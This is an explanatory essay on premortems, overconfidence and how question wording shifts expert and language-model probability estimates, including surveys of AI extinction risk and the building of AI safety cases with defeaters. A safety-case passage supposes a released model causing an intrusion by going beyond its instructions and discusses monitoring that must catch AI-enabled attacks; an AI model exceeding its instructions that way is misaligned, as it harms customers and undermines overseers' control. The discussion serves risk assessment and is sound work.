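Walters and colleagues tested whether contrary reasons correct people's confidence or merely lower it. They compared the usual exercise of giving such reasons with a new one, in which people name information they don't have. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*, written by one of the researchers, gives the example of guessing whether a Subway meatball sandwich or a McDonald's Quarter Pounder with cheese has more calories. Someone who guesses the Quarter Pounder might realize that they don't know how many meatballs are in the sandwich.

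In one of the experiments, 254 people from a university subject pool answered multiple-choice questions with four options. One group named two pieces of missing information for each question, another gave two reasons why a different answer could be right, and a control group did neither. The control group's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points. The gap was about 18 points for those who gave contrary reasons and 16 for those who named missing information.

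The next experiment, which is more important for premortems, used questions from nine topics, such as state populations and calorie counts. People were overconfident in some topics and underconfident in others. Naming missing information lowered confidence only in topics where it had been too high. Giving contrary reasons, a technique INSEAD Knowledge calls "a blunt instrument", lowered confidence by about the same amount in both kinds of topic, so it made underconfidence worse.

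If premortems work the same way as the explanation effect, they will raise even an estimate that was already too high. A study in which premortems lowered overconfidence would therefore be little help in predicting their effect on a committee that wasn't overconfident.

If the committee listed what it doesn't know instead, its estimate could still become less accurate. "We don't know how many customers will switch off their logs" is a fair reason for uncertainty, and the answer could be reassuring. But Walters and colleagues expect people who think about unknowns to move toward giving every possible answer the same probability, which is 50% when there are two. That makes sense for someone who is 90% sure of the answer to a question about a sandwich, but a committee choosing between "incident" and "no incident" would move up from 2% toward 50%, even if 2% was already too high. The committee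 could instead ask its members to move toward the frequency of incidents in comparable releases, although 40 releases without an incident give only a rough estimate of that frequency.

In 2009, Herzog and Hertwig proposed another use of doubt, in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, make a second one, and average the two. If the committee did this with its 2% and 6%, it would report 4%. This is better than both estimates if the real frequency is between 3% and 5%. Outside that range, one of the originals is better, but the committee doesn't know which. If it has no reason to trust one more than the other, it should average them, because choosing by coin toss would give an average Brier score 0.0004 worse than reporting 4%, whatever the real frequency is.

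### Asking how the truth could fall outside the range

In formal elicitation, the facilitator often tries to get experts to widen their ranges. Suppose a committee member thinks between 1% and 3% of releases like this one lead to the incident. The facilitator could say, "Imagine the real figure is above 3%. Can you think of an explanation?" The facilitator would then ask the same about a figure below 1%.

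*Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of this on 110 students at the Polytechnic University of Turin. For each of ten quantities, such as the area of Italy, the students began with the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then filled in the probabilities between them. The researchers asked some students whether they could explain a true value outside these limits, and told those who could to widen their range. Other students considered an imaginary bet that would pay them €1 if the true value was inside their range and cost them €100 if it wasn't. Those who refused the bet had to widen their range.

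The students widened only about a third of their ranges. The truth fell outside their 90% ranges about half the time instead of 10%, and neither looking for an explanation nor the bet made a clear difference. Looking for an explanation led to significantly more revisions than the bet did, but not to significantly fewer misses.

Ferretti and colleagues got slightly better results by asking the students whether they would rather bet that the truth was above or below their middle estimate. Someone who really considers both equally likely should have no preference. About half the time, the students did have one, and they then moved their estimate in that direction.

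How much this helped depended on how the students had given their answers. Some had named values for set probabilities, such as the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. Of the bets these students chose, 59% led them to revise toward the truth and 32% away from it. Others had given probabilities for set values, and their revisions moved toward the truth no more often than away from it.

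A committee could ask the same question: "Would you rather bet that the real frequency is above 2% or below it?" A member who estimated 2% but immediately answers "above" probably should have given a higher number. The committee can learn this without asking anyone to imagine a lawsuit.

*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2023) reports two more experiments by three of the same researchers. Again, neither imaginary bets nor explanations did much to correct ranges that were too narrow. A better method was to multiply the width of each range automatically and then ask people for their probabilities again, using the wider range.

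Widening people's ranges by a fixed multiplier helps because the ranges are nearly always too narrow, even though the multiplier contains no information about the question. This is somewhat discouraging for anyone who hopes that careful thought will cure overconfidence. A committee that multiplies every risk estimate by three uses a similar rule, but without the same evidence that its estimates all err in one direction.

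#### Showing people the whole range

Another way to widen people's ranges is to show them every possible answer from the start. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the possible answers into intervals and had people give each one a probability, totalling 100%. For a temperature forecast, the intervals might be "40–49°F", "50–59°F" and so on, with open-ended ones at the top and bottom. The researchers then calculated a 90% range from these probabilities.

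In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh predicted the high temperature one month ahead. When they directly gave a range they were 90% sure of, it contained the true temperature 74% of the time. With the interval method, this rose to 88%, close to the 90% target. In the second experiment, 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, DC, and the interval method raised the rate from 29% to 74%. That is still too low, but the improvement is much larger than the Turin students got from looking for explanations.

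The ranges were wider, but their midpoints were no closer to the true temperature. If the same happened to the committee, a decision based on its best guess would be no better informed.

In the second experiment, the choice of intervals also affected how wide people's ranges were, though it did not significantly affect how often the ranges contained the truth. A form that offers "0–1%, 1–2%, 2–3% and over 3%" could lead to a very different answer from one that offers "0–10%, 10–20%" and so on up to 100%. For a rare harm, nearly all the useful detail is between 0% and 10%, which the second form treats as a single interval.

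The method doesn't reduce every kind of overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, had people predict sports games or other participants' preferences and then state their confidence, sometimes by placing bets. Giving probabilities for the whole range of outcomes usually made people more overconfident, which Hu and Simmons had not expected. They think doing so reinforced what people already believed.

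Both findings can be true, because Haran and colleagues measured whether a range was wide enough, while Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a particular prediction. A committee member who spreads probabilities over ten intervals might give a wide enough range and also feel surer that the release will be fine.

### Language models given a premortem

Language models are convenient for this kind of research because a researcher can give the same model the same question with and without a premortem, and it won't remember its first answer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones et al., 2025) used this approach to test 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics, weather and other subjects. All the questions resolved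 in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

One prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 each added something to that request. The premortem prompt told the model to "imagine two scenarios", one in which a year had passed and the outcome had "definitely occurred", and one in which it had definitely not occurred. The model had to explain what led to each result before giving its forecast.

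The premortem lowered the average Brier score by 0.008 compared with the plain prompt, a slight improvement that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.774 after correction for testing many prompts). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −0.019 to 0.003, so the data fit anything from a modest benefit to a very small harm. For comparison, the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

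A simpler analysis, which ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models, gave a larger improvement of 0.013. This looked significant on its own (*p* = 0.019) but not after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.089). The correction matters because even if none of the 37 prompts had any effect, we would expect one or two to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

The prompt also described both an incident and a quiet year, which made it closer to the paired exercise than to Klein's premortem. That may be why it hardly changed the average forecast, which was 45.3% with the plain prompt and 46.9% with the premortem prompt. Hirt and Markman found that a second explanation can cancel out the effect of the first in people, and something similar may happen in language models. A prompt that described only the failure might have improved or worsened the forecasts more.

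The wording didn't fit the questions very well either. The models had to look back from a year in the future, but the questions were about the next few weeks, and few companies would use a premortem set a year ahead for such short-term forecasts.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. One combined the premortem with a request to imagine other scenarios, and another combined it with several techniques from research on human forecasters. Neither significantly changed accuracy. All six models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to models companies use now.

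Two prompts in the first study made the forecasts significantly worse. One told the models to start with a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information, as many textbooks would recommend. It worsened the Brier score by 0.030, almost four times the premortem's apparent benefit. Procedures that sound rigorous can therefore make forecasts worse, which is a good reason to test premortems rather than assume they can't hurt.

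The more promising prompts were questions about similar cases. One was how often similar events had happened before, and another was in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. After correction for multiple tests, both still improved accuracy in the simpler analysis but not in the main one. A committee could ask either question in a minute or two before starting its premortem.

### How many releases a direct check would need

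The most direct way to check the committee's estimate is to count incidents across many comparable releases. Suppose the real frequency is either 2% or 6%, and the committee wants to know which. It accepts a 5% chance of concluding that the frequency is higher than 2% when it isn't, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it is 6%. A standard approximation gives the number of releases it needs:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.02)]² ≈ 116

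The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 116 releases, the committee should expect about two incidents if the real frequency is 2% and seven if it is 6%. When events are this rare, the normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of releases needed. An exact calculation gives 131, with the committee rejecting the 2% figure if it sees six or more incidents.

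Even this understates the difficulty, because the real frequency may be neither 2% nor 6%. To find out which estimate scores better, the committee has to determine whether the frequency is above or below the 4% break-even point. The number of releases this takes depends on how far the frequency is from 4%. The table uses the same approximation and error rates.

| Real frequency | Better estimate | Releases needed to show it |
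|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 180 |
| 3% | 2% | About 2,170 |
| 5% | 6% | About 2,560 |
| 8% | 6% | About 190 |

No single developer will release 2,560 comparable models. The calculation also assumes that releases are independent, which they aren't. If ten products share the same login system, one flaw could cause ten incidents, and the committee would learn much less from them than from ten separate failures. Models and safeguards change so quickly that the first release in the sample might have little in common with the last.

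When the real frequency is 3% or 5%, choosing the wrong estimate makes little difference to the average score. A committee would learn more about whether premortems help by testing them on events that happen often. Before each release, its members could predict whether at least one customer will switch off the logs within a month, or whether the monitoring will catch an attempted intrusion. Telling a frequency of 20% from one of 40% takes only about 29 cases.

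A company could randomly assign some committees to do a premortem before making these predictions, while the others spend the same time discussing the release as usual. It could then compare the two groups' Brier scores and check whether the premortem committees gave especially high probabilities to the events that happened. If they gave higher probabilities to everything, the premortem probably only inflated their estimates.

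This would still be an imperfect test of the original 6% estimate. People learning to predict whether customers will switch off their logs get regular feedback, but people predicting $10 million intrusions may never see one. The same exercise could also improve a 30% forecast but worsen a 2% forecast, especially if it moves both toward 50%.

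## How wording affects estimates of AI risk, and which way those estimates err

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to failure-framed or neutral questions and compared their probability estimates, either for a single release or for AI risk in general. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who varied the wording of a question about AI or the scale for the answer. Some of them randomly assigned AI experts to the different versions, so their results show how much experts' estimates depend on how the question is asked. Nobody in these studies had to explain a failure, so the results can't show what effect that would have. Most of the questions were also about human extinction or events decades away, so there are no outcomes yet to show which wording gave more accurate estimates.

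Before-and-after surveys provide weaker evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Any change in their answers could have come from persuasive arguments rather than from picturing the disaster.

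### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of this kind involved the response format, the scale on which people give their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chances of global disasters. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%.

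In a follow-up survey, the institute questioned people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

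The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The new median is close to the figure given for a newborn becoming president, which suggests that people based their answers on the examples. But the format could matter too. Most percentages people see in daily life are between about 5% and 95%, while "1 in X" usually describes lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other.

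Readers of the announcement proposed a test to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One group would see rare events (0.0003% for lightning) and answer in percentages, while another would see common ones (1 in 6 for a die landing on five) and answer as "1 in X". The examples would be responsible if only the first group gave tiny answers, and the format would be responsible if only the second did.

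A researcher at the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a critic replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If it shrank from a factor of 750,000 to 1,000, an expert's estimate of 3% would still become 0.003%.

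The tournament's background material on AI also gave experts seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The median final estimate among AI experts was 3%, and nobody knows what it would have been without the list.

The choice of form could affect the release committee's estimate more than the premortem did. A member who writes "2%" on one form might write "1 in 10,000" on a form that mentions lightning, a 200-fold difference, whereas the premortem only tripled the estimate. The committee should therefore use the same form before and after a premortem. Otherwise, it won't know whether the form or the premortem changed the estimate.

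The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute describes a "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, in which people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. If that is right, a committee could underestimate the risk of the intrusion before its premortem and overestimate it afterwards.

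### Three questions about extinction

The best evidence on how wording affects AI experts' estimates is a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results, and its final version came out in October 2025. Each researcher got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means below come from the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

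| What the question asked about | People | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

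Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the researchers who were asked about losing control gave answers that were 3.2 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 5.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey, with far fewer people, found a difference in the same direction.

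This is the survey's closest question to a failure-framed one, because the second wording includes a cause. The effect was modest compared with the one in the public survey. If the committee's odds rose by the same factor as this survey's mean, its estimate would go from 2% to about 2.5%. With the median instead of the mean, the estimate would go to about 4%, but medians exaggerate small changes when most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

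The answers also varied so widely that a trial comparing two groups of experts would need about 920 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference. Very few panels are that large. Recording each expert's estimate before and after the exercise should considerably reduce the number of people needed, since much of the variation comes from experts' initial disagreement.

The fourth question had the lowest mean, even though respondents were told to assume that very capable AI will exist and "extremely bad" could cover disasters other than extinction. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% between that outcome and four others. Support theory predicts that listing the alternatives to a failure will lower its estimated probability. But the fourth question differed from the others in several ways, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between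 the first two.

#### When, instead of how likely

Wording had a larger effect on predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how likely AI was to reach a milestone within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

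A possible explanation is that asking when an event will have a 90% chance of having happened suggests that it will happen eventually, while asking how likely it is by a certain year allows the answer "not very". The committee would also have to choose between asking "How likely is the incident within 12 months?" and "How many months until there is a 10% chance of it?" Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight.

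The gap was even larger between two descriptions of almost the same achievement. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for automating every *occupation* was 2116. Those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult case may have made full automation seem further away, just as explaining a failure makes it seem more likely. But only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the gap may have other causes.

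#### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some ask people to assume AI will one day outperform humans at everything. He says almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and notes that nobody asks them to justify their numbers.

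The objection about the assumption looks weaker because the three extinction questions omitted the assumption and still produced higher means than the question that included it. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, since researchers who had analyzed the problem thoroughly should not have found extinction more likely when the question narrowed it to a single cause.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The criticism is fair, but naming a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the version of the question that came closest to naming one had the highest median.

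Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers volunteering more often. It doesn't show that the 5% is accurate, and Grace warns that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the same question is framed differently.

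Grace also considers whether people who answer "5%" mean something far smaller. She argues that somebody whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the college graduates gave a median of 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on the other, so rounding can't be the only way a tiny estimate becomes 5%. Her stronger points are that she knows of only one study that has found this effect, and that the tiny answers may be the less reliable ones. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them since.

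### The panel with three futures

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

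*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that even the survey's slowest scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and might take the slow scenario to be the least progress possible. The paper suggested replacing that scenario with one in which progress more or less stops.

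One of the report's authors replied that panelists were only asked to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, which suggests that people disagreed about the present as well as the future. The author accepted that framing matters and said LEAP includes experiments to measure its effect.

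Both sides have a point. A "best match" instruction settles how people should classify slow futures, but reading about robots and capable software agents could still make progress seem more likely. The institute could test this by giving half the panel the critic's version.

The second disagreement was about what the answers meant. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The critic compared this to an election forecast, where expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

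The release committee could make the same mistake by asking, "A year from now, what share of security experts will say that our model caused the incident?" Suppose a member thinks there is a 2% chance of an incident that every expert will blame on the model. The average share across all possible futures is 2%, but the most likely share is zero, and the member could reasonably give either answer. Another member might answer 30% while being certain that an ambiguous incident will happen and that 30% of experts will blame the model.

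The institute's researcher first defended the use of probabilities because the forecasts appealed to the panel's eventual collective judgment. But in December 2025 the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data did not change, but anyone who had used the 23% as a probability in a risk model would have to reconsider it.

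### Wording and language models

A developer could use language models to find questions that are unusually sensitive to wording before asking experts. The results can't show how much wording would affect people's answers.

A model's probabilities should at least obey the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in three models with questions about future events. It checked whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes, such as an event and its opposite, added up to 1, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. It also checked that a narrow event never got a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%.

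When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in a single chat, violations became much rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate dropped to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. These figures don't measure how large the inconsistencies were.

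If the committee asks a model for the chance of the incident in one chat and the chance of a year without it in another, it might get 6% and 90%. These add up to only 96%, which would be a sign that the wording had affected at least one answer. In a single chat, the model would probably give 6% and 94%, but it might get the second number just by subtracting the first from 100. Separate chats are therefore better for detecting framing effects and a single chat is better for getting consistent numbers, but neither makes the 6% accurate.

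The way new information is introduced also affects models' probability estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model configurations a situation, a statement about it and then another sentence that made the statement more or less likely. This sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". On average, the models' probabilities moved in the correct direction by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the configuration. In 13 of the 15 configurations, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence was presented as hearsay.

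The experiment can't show which wording worked better, because discounting hearsay is sensible and the data didn't include the correct size for the change. It suggests that "the incident happened" and "an engineer thinks the incident could happen" may affect a model's estimate differently even when the details are identical. Schoenegger and colleagues' premortem prompt might therefore have given different results with different wording.

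Asking for several estimates instead of one doesn't reliably help either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang compared single estimates with sets of five. In one example, gpt-6.1-sol estimated a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. In a separate call, it gave five weighted estimates between 0.5% and 5%, which averaged 1.925%. That is practically the same as the single estimate, though the set of five looks more careful.

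In the same study, asking models to weight each of their five estimates made the estimates less accurate than asking for the five estimates alone. On problems with a calculable answer, the average error grew by 2.75 percentage points, and the gap between differently framed versions of the same problem grew by 3.88 points. Most of this came from asking for the weights, since averaging the same five estimates with or without the weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

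### Forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Experts' forecasts of AI progress seem to have been too low more often than too high. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, experts in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI advances that later happened, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

Those two averages are limited evidence because they leave out the advances that did not happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 10% to each of 100 milestones would average only 10% on the ten that occurred. The experts' higher average could mean that they knew more about AI, or that they gave higher probabilities to everything.

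A more direct comparison comes from the tournament's question about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The median superforecaster estimated $35 million, and the median expert estimated $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, although that figure is very uncertain. So the superforecasters' estimate was probably much too low, and the experts' was at least closer.

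The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also changed their forecasts quickly. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2060, but a year later the date was 2047. This suggests that a year of progress had surprised them. However, the predicted dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks had moved later since 2016.

Early scores favor people who expected rapid progress, because a prediction that AI won't do something by 2030 can turn out wrong as early as 2026, while a prediction that it will can't be ruled out until the deadline. For example, people could tell from GPT-4's cost, before 2024 began, that a $35 million forecast for that year was too low, but they couldn't have known that a forecast was too high until the year ended. The evidence so far suggests that superforecasters underestimated recent progress,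 and that AI experts may have underestimated it by less.

### Why that doesn't settle the risk of harm

A forecast of harm combines judgments about how capable AI will become and how likely it is to cause the harm once it is that capable. AI milestones and the cost of training runs provide evidence about how capable AI will become.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

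Suppose a panelist accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats slow progress as the only alternative. The panelist's overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the panelist should raise the estimate to 10%. Having underestimated progress is therefore a good reason to worry more if the 10% is about right. But if the true risk under rapid progress is only 1%, the original 3.6% was too high, even though the panelist underestimated progress.

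The record of progress forecasts doesn't test that 10%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and companies less time to adapt, but some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. Similarly, a release committee that learns its model writes software better than expected still doesn't know whether attackers will use it, or whether the company's monitoring will catch them.

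In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The experts were less surprised by recent progress, but that isn't a strong reason to trust their higher estimates. The participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so checking those forecasts can't do much to show which group was right about extinction.

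Forecasts of harm itself would be a better test, but LEAP's forecasts will take years to resolve. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the median member of the public gives 35%.

Cybercrime may provide an earlier indication. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total will be known long before the pace of AI progress through 2030 is, so even this forecast can't be scored properly for several years. The total also covers much more than AI-enabled crime, and it could rise because more victims report their losses.

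The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because the models had already been released.

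## Failure-framed questions in AI safety cases and risk models

If the wording of a question can change an expert's estimate so much, a developer that wants to justify a release should show more than a probability. It can write a safety case, which lays out the reasoning and evidence so others can check each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

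In a safety case, a failure-framed question can help people find doubts about the argument and can affect how confident they are in a claim.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The release committee's main claim might be "Releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of a $10 million intrusion." The context says what the claim covers: this model, with its ability to run commands, used by the customers the company expects, for 12 months. Evidence includes test results and incident records. The argument explains why the evidence establishes the claim, usually by way of smaller claims such as these:

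- The model refuses to help with intrusions.
- Nobody can run a dangerous command without a second person's approval.
- The monitoring detects any intrusion in time to keep the damage below $10 million.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. The developer allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. The total stays within seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the last one ends, so the developer has to state that as a separate claim, and a reviewer can then ask whether it is true.

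A doubt of this kind is called a defeater. Suppose the committee's evidence for its monitoring claim is a test in which the system caught all 20 staged intrusions. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a real intrusion that went unnoticed for a month. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the engineers who built the monitoring also chose the intrusions. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim. For example, the company ran its test with the logs on, but customers can switch them off.

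### Raising and resolving a defeater

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method for building and challenging such cases. The developer first makes the best argument it can. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The committee's three claims don't meet this standard, because the model could also cause an intrusion by going beyond its instructions. The committee would have to add a claim about this possibility or show that no other route to an intrusion exists.

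The developer also has to weigh its evidence by asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, for a claim *c* and evidence *e*, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, around 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a perfect test score is 90% likely if the monitoring works for customers. If it fails because customers switch off their logs, a perfect score is still 80% likely, because the company's engineers left the logs on during the test. The measure is 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, so the perfect score is almost worthless as evidence about customers. People who have just explained an outcome tend to skip this comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend making it in words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers.

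Next comes the search for defeaters. Here is what happens when somebody raises the one about the logs:

1. The team attaches the doubt to the step it threatens. The monitoring claim now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main one.
2. Engineers investigate, collecting evidence for and against the doubt.
3. If customers can't switch off the logs after all, the team rejects the defeater and records why. If they can, the company has to change the product or the argument. If the engineers can't tell, the claim remains unsupported.
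4. The company may accept a minor doubt that it can't remove, but only after assessing how likely the resulting harm is and how bad it would be.

The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard "indefeasibility".

Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't provide a method for the risk assessment in the fourth step, and that nobody can say much about how likely unimagined attacks are. The committee therefore still needs expert probabilities, even if the rest of its safety case is purely logical.

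### How this differs from a premortem

People looking for defeaters usually go through the argument one step at a time. In a premortem, participants assume the whole release has failed and work back to the causes, so they can find a route to failure that no claim in the safety case mentions. The search for defeaters is better at ensuring that somebody deals with each doubt. After their premortems, few of the game developers in Roose and colleagues' study fixed the complexity they had worried about. In Assurance 2.0, such an unresolved doubt would leave the main claim unsupported.

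Barrett and colleagues recommend using both. They suggest that the team writing a safety case hold regular sessions to attack it, with a premortem as one of the aids. Their premortem question is "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" This is milder than Klein's, because the failure is a possibility instead of a certainty and the team has to give only one reason instead of all of them. It is also about the failure of the argument, which can happen without an incident. The monitoring claim could be false for a year without anyone attacking a customer, so a committee that wants to know about both kinds of failure should ask a separate question about each.

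Writing a safety case may make people too confident, since they spend weeks explaining why a release will be safe. A premortem could offset this by having them imagine that the release failed and explain why. This argument applies better to safety-case writers than to people who have spent weeks studying attacks, though nobody appears to have tested it on either group.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more demanding "countercase", a full safety case for the opposite conclusion. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a related approach, eliminative argumentation, which attempts to refute every reason why the main claim could be false. It resembles a premortem in which the team has to answer every reason for failure it lists. It depends on the list being complete, and Savannah River's premortems missed about a quarter of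 the risks that teams later registered.

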